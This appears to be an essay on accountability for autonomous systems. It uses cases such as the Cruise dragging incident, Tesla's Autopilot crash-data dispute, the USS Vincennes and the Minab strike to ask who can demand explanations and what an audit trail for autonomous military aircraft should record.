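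On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the taxi began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

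An accurate log of the software's decisions could still have misled a reader. It would have shown a side impact followed by a routine move to the kerb. The reader would have needed the camera footage to learn that the car was dragging somebody.

Cruise had that footage within hours. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the day after the crash. In those meetings Cruise's staff tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, expecting officials to notice it themselves. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued the permits for the driverless cars, said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise also showed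 journalists a clip that ended at the first stop, and its first crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive them. Federal prosecutors took a harsher view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities commission $112,500.

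These penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The Department of Motor Vehicles hurt Cruise far more by suspending its permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the collision. Cruise soon stopped its driverless operations across the country. The department could act so quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The omission came to light because agencies that had dealt with the company compared what they knew.

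### Benavides v. Tesla

Cruise got into trouble over what it told people about data it had. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla said for years that it didn't have the data.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

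After a crash, a Tesla's computer packs its Autopilot data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the file to make a video showing what the car detected and what its software was planning, so it is close to a decision log. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Tesla's servers confirmed receiving the snapshot on the night of one fatal crash, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's two control units to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied what he could and told the investigator that the data was corrupted.

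Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021, and the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla searched for the snapshot using the identification numbers of the car's computer and of the trip, found neither number, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. Tesla told the court in May 2024 that it had nothing more to produce.

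The police still had the control units, and the plaintiffs obtained them that August. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected because starting the unit could trigger updates that would overwrite the file. The two sides eventually agreed on a way to copy the memory. In October, the hacker opened the copy and within minutes found the deleted data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

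The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence and asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule in their favour without a trial on whether the car was defective. Bloom refused in April 2025. She was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld or tried to destroy anything, but found that it had been negligent, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and examining the data. By then they had all the data they had asked for, with three months to go before the trial. (In a separate Florida case, CleanTechnica (2025) reported, another judge did find that Tesla had deliberately disregarded orders to hand over documents.)

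The snapshot had been on Tesla's servers all along, but it could not be used in the court case until outsiders found another copy, which was possible only because the police had kept the hardware for five years. If a regulator had held even a receipt for the file, Tesla could not have concluded that the car never sent it.

The recovered data did not settle who was to blame. A video made from it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles an hour, a car would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

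In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Tesla called that dispute irrelevant when it asked Bloom to throw out the verdict. She declined in February 2026.

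Tesla's appeal appears to be undecided. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July in support of Tesla, argues that no car made in 2019 could have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and overriding the safety features. It also argues that such large awards will discourage companies from adding new safety technology. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That cut would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

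Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that the same recovery would now be impossible. Tighter security may well prevent tampering, but it also keeps the record from people it might help unless someone outside the company can access it.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it is operating. The article lists particular fields for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, but not for most other systems. Logs of remote biometric identification must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

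Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Six months is short for anyone who may have to sue. Benavides Leon's family filed its case almost two years after the crash, and the requests for the crash data began two years after that.

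These logs are mainly for the authorities, who can demand them with a reasoned request. Ojewale and colleagues likewise describe Article 12 as a way for regulators to verify that a system operated as intended. The deployer also benefits, because the provider's instructions must explain how to collect and interpret the logs. A person affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role, but neither that person nor the public has a right under the Act to see the log.

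None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them, as the European Commission had proposed in November 2025. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, the logging articles will not apply directly to cars or civil aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, but the Commission must take Article 12 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The exclusion for military aircraft is broader, because Article 2(3) excludes all AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public or private organisations. If a vendor sold the same software to a border police force, that use would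 not be excluded, but the logging duties would apply only if it counted as high-risk.

### A recorder for robots, and different levels for different readers

Winfield and Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of a flight recorder, to store its sensor data and relevant parts of its internal state. They also wanted accident investigations, since aviation earned public trust through its investigators as well as its recorders. Winfield's later exoskeleton exercise in Bristol tried out both on a small scale.

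IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard published in 2021 by the engineering association IEEE. It sets separate levels of transparency, from zero to five, for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. An aircraft could reach a high level for investigators and a low one for the public, which suits a machine whose details are partly secret better than a single score would. A buyer could write the levels into a contract, which would require the maker to provide for investigators before the first flight. But the standard covers only what a system makes available. It doesn't authorize investigators to enter a hangar or give injured people anyone to complain to.

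### What carries over to military aircraft

Much of the engineering would transfer easily to military aircraft. An air force could fit crash-resistant recorders, keep the documents needed to decode them, and send a receipt for each flight's data to somebody other than the manufacturer. After a crash, investigators could copy the memory before anyone switched the computer on. They would also want the raw images as well as the recorded decisions, because without them an error like the Cruise taxi's could look like normal behaviour.

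Civil recorders are bright orange and carry underwater beacons so that searchers can find them. In wartime, an air force that loses an aircraft over enemy territory would prefer that nobody found its recorder, and may want the memory to erase itself. That does not justify losing the records of exercises at home, where both of the invented flights took place.

Civil aviation investigators publish what happened and why, even though cockpit recordings are sensitive and few people ever hear them. An air force could similarly publish the sequence of events and withhold the range of its radar, so secrecy is a weaker objection to disclosure than it may seem.

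Independent oversight is much harder to transfer to military aircraft. The Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft, so Annex 13 does not require an independent investigation when a military aircraft crashes, and armed forces generally convene their own accident boards. There is also no obvious military equivalent of the California department that suspended Cruise's permits. The US Air Force buys its uncrewed jets, operates them and judges whether they are safe to fly.

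When a military aircraft harms a civil one, civil investigators can still examine military equipment and report on it publicly. In January 2025 a US Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people, and the NTSB led the investigation. It read the helicopter's recorders, tested the altimeters of other helicopters from the same unit, and published the results. Both aircraft had human pilots, so the case did not test whether the NTSB could get a vendor's planner logs.

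The light aircraft that dived to avoid the jet might also qualify for an investigation, because Annex 13 counts a broken wrist as a serious injury, and a serious injury to someone on board makes the event an accident. Civil investigators could start with the light aircraft and ask the Air Force for the jet's records. The rider thrown from a horse near the desert town could not count on such an investigation, because for people on the ground Annex 13 covers only injuries from contact with an aircraft or its parts, or from jet blast. A fall from a frightened horse would not qualify even if the aircraft had been a civil one.

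## To whom must armed forces explain what an autonomous system did?

Civil investigators can examine a military jet's actions only when it harms a civil aircraft. After other accidents, the armed force's own rules largely determine who gets an explanation. Several of those rules require AI systems to be traceable, but only by people inside the force.

### Traceable by whom?

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. One is that its systems should be "traceable", which requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its use in operations. It also requires auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The Defense Innovation Board, the panel of outside advisers that drafted the principles, had written "technical experts" instead of "relevant personnel". The department's wording covers more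 people, since a commander or a military lawyer can be relevant without being an engineer. But the rider thrown from a horse near the desert town isn't personnel, so the principle doesn't entitle the rider to an explanation.

The principle also applies to the technology in general, not to particular events. The department could satisfy it with good manuals and test reports and still have no record of who sent the "type 12" message before the aircraft left its search area.

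Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, applies these principles to weapons that use AI. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and displays, and commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior Pentagon officials must approve most weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

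The uncrewed jets may not need that review. According to *Compliance by Design I* (2026), a post on the Lieber Institute's law-of-war blog at the US Military Academy, the mission software from Anduril and Shield AI proposes actions but does not authorize lethal force by itself. If that stays true in service, the directive would probably class the jets as semi-autonomous, which would exempt them from the review.

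The UK's equivalent is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024. It implements an earlier British principle that "relevant individuals" must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in the means to do so. Because the British rule covers outputs, it comes closer to covering specific events, such as an aircraft turning left out of a training range. NATO's 2021 principle of "explainability and traceability" requires AI applications to be understandable and transparent but does not specify to whom. It leaves the checking to NATO or national governments.

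None of these texts is a statute, and under the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, a new board set up to remove obstacles can waive requirements that Congress has not written into law. In the strategy, Pete Hegseth, who heads what is now called the Department of War, told the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than deploying imperfect AI. The strategy did not abolish the traceability principle, but a programme could now ask the board to waive it.

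### Two inquiries into one crash

The US Air Force normally holds two inquiries after a major aircraft accident. The first, a safety investigation, exists only to prevent another accident. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force treats their analysis and recommendations as privileged and withholds them from the public, the courts and anyone deciding on discipline. An accident investigation follows, usually under a different senior officer. It receives the factual evidence from the first inquiry but not the confidential statements, takes its own testimony, and produces a report for relatives, the press and possible lawsuits. The officer in charge gives an opinion on the cause, but federal law bars the use of that opinion as evidence in a civil suit over the accident.

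The Air Force defends the secrecy of the first inquiry with the same argument that civil aviation makes for cockpit recordings, which is that people speak more openly when their words are kept private. If a mechanic admits early in the inquiry to leaving a fuel cap loose, the Air Force can quickly check every other aircraft. The Supreme Court accepted the arrangement in 1984, when it let the Air Force withhold statements that witnesses had given to safety investigators in confidence and that the makers of an ejection seat wanted to obtain.

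The argument that witnesses speak more candidly when promised confidentiality gives no reason to withhold a decision log, because a machine's records don't depend on such a promise. In a 1963 case about a bomber crash, an American appeals court drew a similar distinction. It let the Air Force withhold what witnesses had said in confidence, but not mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage if those findings could be released without revealing the witnesses' statements.

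Safety investigators can also promise confidentiality to contractors, which may leave outsiders unable to interpret a published log. Suppose the public report includes a log from the flight over the desert town, and only the maker's engineers know what a type 12 message does. If they explained it under a promise of confidentiality, outsiders could see the number 12 but would have no right to the explanation. The second inquiry could ask the engineers again, but they would then be speaking on the record while their company faced a possible lawsuit.

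The public has seen neither kind of report on the YFQ-42A. The two-inquiry system is designed for aircraft that the Air Force owns or operates, so it may not cover a prototype flown by its maker from the maker's own airfield. That gap should matter less once the Air Force flies production aircraft.

### Who else can demand an answer

Several other bodies can question the US armed forces, and their powers differ a good deal.

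| Reviewer | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's operational test office | Test data and programme records | Judges whether a weapon works, not who answers for an incident |
| Department's inspector general | Department records; contractors' documents, by subpoena | The secretary can stop an inquiry on security grounds, but must tell Congress |
| Congress | Documents and testimony, by subpoena; it can also refuse money | Usually needs the majority's support |
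| Allied buyers | Whatever the sale agreement grants | Have to bargain for access before buying |
| Courts | Evidence from the parties to a case | Secrecy and legal immunity |

The test office reports to Congress every year, and a major weapon cannot normally go into full production until the office has reported on its operational tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half. A December 2024 law also requires the department to report to Congress each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Legislators could learn from these reports which weapons exist, but not what a weapon did on a particular occasion.

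An inspector general can challenge an accident report after the fact. In November 2010 an F-22 crashed in Alaska, killing its pilot, Capt. Jeffrey Haney. Investigators blamed Haney for reacting too slowly after the aircraft's oxygen supply failed. In 2013 the inspector general concluded that the evidence in the report did not support that finding to the required standard. The Air Force stood by the finding. The inspector general could make the disagreement public but not impose a different finding.

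In theory, courts can compel more. The pilot who broke a wrist avoiding the uncrewed jet could sue the US government, because a flight over a training range is not combat. The pilot might lose if the court decided the Air Force's choices were matters of policy, which the law protects. A suit against the manufacturer could also fail. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that contractors are generally not liable for a military design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about.

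The government could also refuse to produce the log. The leading American case on state secrets is about an aircraft accident report. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers on board asked for the Air Force's report. The Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953, though no judge had read the report. When it became public decades later, the families found that it described maintenance failures and, in their view, contained no real secrets. They tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005, holding that the Air Force's secrecy claim could reasonably have covered the workings of the bomber itself.

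### What the laws of war add

Outside the United States, the first relevant duty is to review a new weapon before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict, requires a state to decide whether the weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The Lieber Institute post argues that a review of an autonomous aircraft is meaningful only if reviewers can reasonably predict, explain and trace its behaviour. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts comparable reviews as a matter of policy.

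The post suggests that Hivemind's logs could give reviewers the traceability they need. Its sequel, the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), is more cautious, noting that many companies' algorithms are proprietary, which limits how closely even the government can examine them, and that rapid software updates make it hard to keep audit records current. Both posts rely on features the companies designed, and neither describes a legal review that used the logs. The reviewers also work for the state that wants the weapon, and states seldom publish the reviewers' conclusions.

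A second duty arises after an attack. The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of the gravest violations and bring them before a court, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers it customary law that states must investigate war crimes by their own forces. But this duty depends on a suspected crime. If an aircraft bombed a clinic because of a software fault that nobody knew about, there might be no crime to investigate, even though people would still want to know why it happened.

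### How "traceable" fared in Geneva

A treaty could create a wider duty to explain. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single government can block any proposed wording.

A 2024 draft required the effects of autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* reports that Russia wanted to delete the sentence on the grounds that these were not legal categories, and that the United States also opposed it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December working draft of the convention's expert group, did not require traceability. It did provide that states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms"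 to investigate and report incidents that might violate the laws of war, and to take appropriate action. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants in a January consultation wanted the missing language restored.

Paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC treated the paragraph as a way to implement the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated another draft on 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left. That draft omitted "explainable" and the words about investigation, reporting and appropriate action, although it still required states to have internal mechanisms. In den Bosch said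 the paragraph now held only what was needed "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session. A British delegate pointed out that the sentence no longer made clear what the mechanisms were for.

Governments disagreed about the remaining words in that afternoon's debate, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States preferred to delete 39(c) but was willing to keep working on the concepts. Israel objected especially to "traceable", saying it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to the laws of war. Pakistan could not see how anyone could ensure accountability without traceability, and several European and Latin American states wanted to keep the word.

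Israel had a point about the missing standard, since a software team can meet NASA's traceability rule without recording any flights. A speaker from the University of Nottingham defined traceability as "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors". That definition would have answered Israel's objection, because a state could check its own aircraft against it.

States disagreed over whether the text should say they "must" have internal mechanisms for examining incidents. The United States wanted to change "must" to "need to", because it reserved "must" for existing legal obligations and did not think this was one. Britain and South Korea agreed. Russia preferred that states be "encouraged" to have such mechanisms, while Panama wanted to keep "must". The three governments that backed "need to" could therefore accept examining incidents internally, provided the text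 did not present it as an existing legal duty.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The agreed elements include human judgement and control, measures on responsibility and accountability, and a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons. His summary does not mention traceability or internal mechanisms, so it does not show whether either remained in the text after the last night of negotiations. The agreed wording is in the report, listed by the UN's disarmament office as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

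The report is not binding, whatever its exact wording. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated before the adoption that the elements create no new obligations and do not require anyone to share source code or training data. On that reading, a foreign investigator would have no right to the materials needed to replay a decision.

According to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the convention's Review Conference in November gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, a word it chose because some countries objected to "negotiate". The conference did not authorize treaty negotiations, and the parties will decide later whether the instrument is legally binding. Jurist reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient, while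 campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding text.

Even the strictest of these drafts would have given outsiders little information. Paragraph 39(c), as the ICRC describes it, includes no duty to show anyone the trace, and the December text explicitly made the investigation internal.

### USS Vincennes

A 1988 case is good evidence that an internal investigation can still be honest. On 3 July the US cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and accelerating, and the Pentagon repeated that account to journalists the same day.

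The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar and identification data on tape. Navy investigators under Rear Adm. William Fogarty read the tapes and found that the airliner had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. They concluded that Aegis had worked properly, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread its data. The Pentagon published an edited version of their report on 19 August, less than seven weeks after the shooting.

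The Navy used a machine's record to contradict its own sailors on the most important fact of the case, and it made the finding public. Without the tapes, the crew's account might have been accepted, because several people had given it and they probably believed it.

The tapes could not show why a sailor reported that a climbing aircraft was descending. Later analysts have suggested that the system's design was a cause. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number during the encounter, and the old number had passed to a distant American aircraft that was descending to land. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's. If that is what happened, the statement that "Aegis worked properly" was true of the radar but overstated how well the display worked.

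The published report also gave the public a poor idea of where the ship was. In 1992 Adm. William Crowe, who had been the most senior American officer in 1988, acknowledged on television that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired. The investigators had the ship's navigation data. They reported the frightened crew's error in detail, but the ship's position, which was more awkward for the government, stayed out of public view.

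No outsider with the power to impose consequences ever tested the evidence. The UN's civil aviation agency investigated, but relied heavily on the Navy for what happened aboard the ship. Families of the victims sued the United States and companies that built Aegis, but an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the shooting happened in combat. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996, before a judgment. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability. Nobody in the crew was punished. The families received money and a partial explanation, but they were never able to question anyone themselves.

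### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a strike destroyed a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials counted more than 160 dead, most of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and its building had once been part of that base.

In March The New York Times reported the preliminary findings of an American military inquiry, citing officials and others familiar with it. The inquiry found that the United States was responsible and that officers had set the target's coordinates using outdated intelligence that still treated the building as military. Satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the base for about a decade.

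Many people blamed AI almost at once, and American forces were using it in the campaign. Adm. Brad Cooper, who led the operation, said that AI tools were helping staff sift large amounts of data and that humans made the final decisions on what to shoot. The Washington Post reported that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. But neither account shows that Maven or any other AI system proposed, ranked or checked the school as a target. The reported error, an old database entry, could have happened without AI. It is reasonable to suspect that AI might have passed the entry along faster or left people less time to question it, but so far these are allegations.

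To establish whether AI played a part in Minab, an investigator would need the history of the target file: who created the entry, when anyone last compared it with a current image, whether software moved it up a list, and what the officer who approved it saw on the screen. A decision log from the weapon would not be enough. The evidence points to a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to coordinates people have given it, so even a perfect flight record would show only that it arrived where it was sent. The hypothetical jet with the old map had the same problem.

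Few people can force the military to disclose that history. Hegseth said in March that Central Command, which ran the campaign, had appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Hegseth and asked, among other things, whether Maven had identified the school as a target. As members of the minority, they could not issue a subpoena to compel an answer. The families in Minab have no realistic way to sue in an American court, for much the same reason that the families of the Flight 655 victims had none. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court.

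### Should the forces review themselves?

Armed forces have good reasons to review incidents internally. Their investigators understand the aircraft, hold the security clearances and can reach a crash site in a war zone. The armed forces can also ground a fleet the same night, which a court cannot do. A detailed public account of why an uncrewed jet failed to recognise a threat would also show an enemy how to cause the same failure again.

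The safety record also supports their case. In 1947 the US Air Force had about 44 major accidents for every 100,000 hours of flying, and in recent years it has usually had about two or fewer. Much of the improvement came from better engines and simulators, but much also came from thousands of confidential inquiries whose lessons reached other squadrons quickly. The service has a strong interest in investigating accidents well because bad investigations lead to further losses of aircraft and crews. The YFQ-42A's quick return to flight also fits their argument.

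These arguments are persuasive about finding and fixing faults, but much weaker when the people who ordered the review may have caused the accident. In April 2010 an Air Force CV-22 Osprey crashed in Afghanistan, killing four people. Brig. Gen. Donald Harvel, who led the investigation, concluded that a loss of engine power had probably contributed. The command that had appointed him disagreed and attached a dissent to his report. Harvel later said he had been pressed to change his finding. The flight recorder could have helped settle the dispute, but American forces destroyed the wreck before anyone had retrieved it. To its credit, the Air Force published both opinions. But that depended on a general close to retirement refusing to change his finding, and not every investigator will refuse.

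Internal investigators also tend to stop at the physical cause. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry traced the fire to leaking fuel and a hot pipe. The government then asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, for an independent review, and in 2009 he gave the families an account of who was responsible. He reported that BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the Ministry of Defence had between them produced a safety assessment that missed the danger, and he named individuals.

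Armed forces argue that witnesses speak more candidly when promised confidentiality. This is the hardest of their arguments to test, because nobody can count the admissions that witnesses would have withheld without that promise. Critics can accept the argument and still ask for technical records such as the software version, the settings file and the time at which an operator's message arrived, because keeping a mechanic's statement confidential doesn't require withholding any of these.

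Armed forces can also keep secrets while explaining publicly what their software did. After the Nimrod review, Britain created an accident investigation branch that sits inside the Ministry of Defence but outside the army, navy and air force. Its investigators supported the inquiry into the loss of a Watchkeeper, a British Army drone that crashed while landing in Wales in October 2014. According to the published report, the drone's computer wrongly registered a touchdown and pushed the nose towards the ground. The crew had switched on an override that stopped the drone from abandoning the landing by itself. Readers can see what the software and the crew each did and how their actions combined, and Britain went on flying the Watchkeeper for years afterwards.

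A minister still heads the British arrangement, and its investigators decide what to leave out of the published report. Someone who suspects that they left out the wrong thing can't check the report against the data.

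## What would an audit trail for autonomous military aircraft have to record?

Even an independent investigator cannot publish information that was never recorded. The engineers' log of the flight over the desert town left four of eight questions unanswered, so designers have to consider what outsiders will ask when choosing which fields to record.

Much of what the audit trail should record has already been proposed, mostly in papers about other machines. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail for language models that records versions, settings, approvals and waivers, with a named owner for each decision. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) asks for the state of the world at each decision point, the options considered and taken, the justifications and the results. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, call for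 tamper-evident logs of what a drone perceived, decided and did, along with versioned policies and ways for people to override the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which covers defence directly, proposes registering every autonomous military system and the state of its model. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on drone swarms in disaster response, lists questions that designers should have to answer, such as what the system is not designed to detect and who decided that.

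In the table, "inferred" marks an item that comes from the accidents and invented cases, not from a published proposal.

| Record | Question that fails without it | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Software build, network weights, settings and maps | Which software and data produced this choice? | Ojewale and colleagues; *Law at the Speed of AI*; maps inferred |
| Mission limits, and every change to them | Was the aircraft still within its orders? | *Law at the Speed of AI* for the mission plan; changes in flight inferred |
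| Known blind spots | Did anyone know it might miss this? | *Crisis Governance at the Joints* |
| Orders, approvals and refusals, with identities | Who decided, and did anybody object? | Ojewale and colleagues for approvals; orders and refusals inferred |
| Sensor data around each significant decision | Was the label right? | Al-Refai and colleagues for perception logs; raw data inferred |
| Options considered and rejected | Was there a safer choice? | *Designing for Accountable Agents* |
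| Link status and handovers | Who was in control, and could they have stopped it? | Inferred |
| Faults and overrides | Did a part fail, or did a person overrule the software? | Al-Refai and colleagues for overrides; faults inferred |
| Synchronised time, with its margin of error | What happened first? | Ojewale and colleagues for time stamps; margin of error inferred |
| Later repairs and software changes | Is this still the aircraft that flew, and has anyone fixed it? | Ojewale and colleagues for software; repairs inferred |

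An aircraft may fly with software that differs from the version on the maker's server. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, suggest stationing electronic-warfare specialists near the front so that they can update Collaborative Combat Aircraft directly, without a vulnerable data link. One aircraft could then carry software that no other aircraft has. Each aircraft should therefore record a hash of every file it loads, at start-up and after each change. A hash of the map file would have helped an investigator trace the jet's left turn to the technician's laptop.

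The audit trail also needs to record mission limits and what caused any change to them. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. The draft does not require states to log any of this, and a state without such a log would struggle to prove that it had complied. In the flight over the town, the only sign of a change was the entry "AREA_LIM changed from 1 to 0". That entry needs another field for the message, rule or person that caused the change.

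People will disagree about which rejected options are worth keeping. *Designing for Accountable Agents* warns that whoever gives an account and whoever demands it may differ on what is relevant. An engineer might keep the ten best-scoring routes, while the injured rider's lawyer wants to know about one that avoided the town at twice the cost. Logging every candidate, with its score or the rule that excluded it, avoids having to guess which ones will matter. The paper also separates the record of a particular task from general information such as the planning method. For an aircraft, that general information should include a dictionary of message types for each software build, so readers can look up a "type 12" message without asking the maker.

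### Orders, refusals and names

An order can change meaning when software interprets it. During a four-hour flight of the YFQ-42A in February 2026, an operator on the ground gave high-level commands that Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software interpreted and carried out, according to the Lieber Institute. If a flight like that went wrong, a court would want a record of both the operator's original command and the task the software derived from it.

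In the design by Ojewale and colleagues, the record of an approval includes the decision-maker's name, the reason, what it covers, any conditions and links to supporting documents. For a target approval, the record also needs to show how old the supporting information was. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian use before a strike. If the log labeled the bus a "military vehicle" without giving a date, the strike could look justified. In Minab, the outdated target entry apparently described a site that had changed about ten years earlier.

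An audit trail would have to record refusals as well as approvals. A technician may object to a map, an officer may turn down a request to attack, or the aircraft's software may reject an order. These refusals are easy to lose because no action follows them, but without them nobody can distinguish a decision that everyone supported from one that several people warned against. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a system that permits certain uses of force only if a separate check for each designated officer returns "allow". Such a system has to process every answer anyway, so it could store the refusals too. The proposal is untested for this purpose, since the paper's worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue flight and lethal weapons are left to a later paper.

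A commander may also approve an action hours before the aircraft carries it out. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that this delay lets the commander deny knowing what the system then did, and that a fast system may give no warning before it causes harm. The approval entry should therefore include what the commander had been told about test results and known blind spots. Hayhurst and colleagues write that commanders currently have no way to measure the risk they accept when they send these aircraft out, or to account ethically for that choice.

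*Crisis Governance at the Joints* raises the questions of how long a system keeps data about its operators and whether anyone could use that data to evaluate them. If the log records names, operators who expect to be evaluated may start giving awkward orders by voice, off the record. The log could instead identify each person by a number, with the names in a separate list that only an investigator or a court can open. Somebody would then have to protect that list for as long as the log is kept.

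### How much space the record needs

As an illustration, suppose an aircraft writes ten decision records a second, at 1 kB each, during a four-hour flight:

- Flight time: 4 × 3,600 = 14,400 seconds
- Decision records: 14,400 × 10 × 1 kB = 144 MB
- One video stream at 50 Mbit/s, or 6.25 MB/s: 14,400 × 6.25 MB = 90 GB

The video takes 625 times as much space as the decisions. Even if each record grew to 20 kB to hold all the rejected options, the decision log would take only 2.9 GB. Saving space is therefore a poor reason to leave out options, orders or settings. It is a better reason to record less sensor data, because a jet may carry several cameras as well as a radar.

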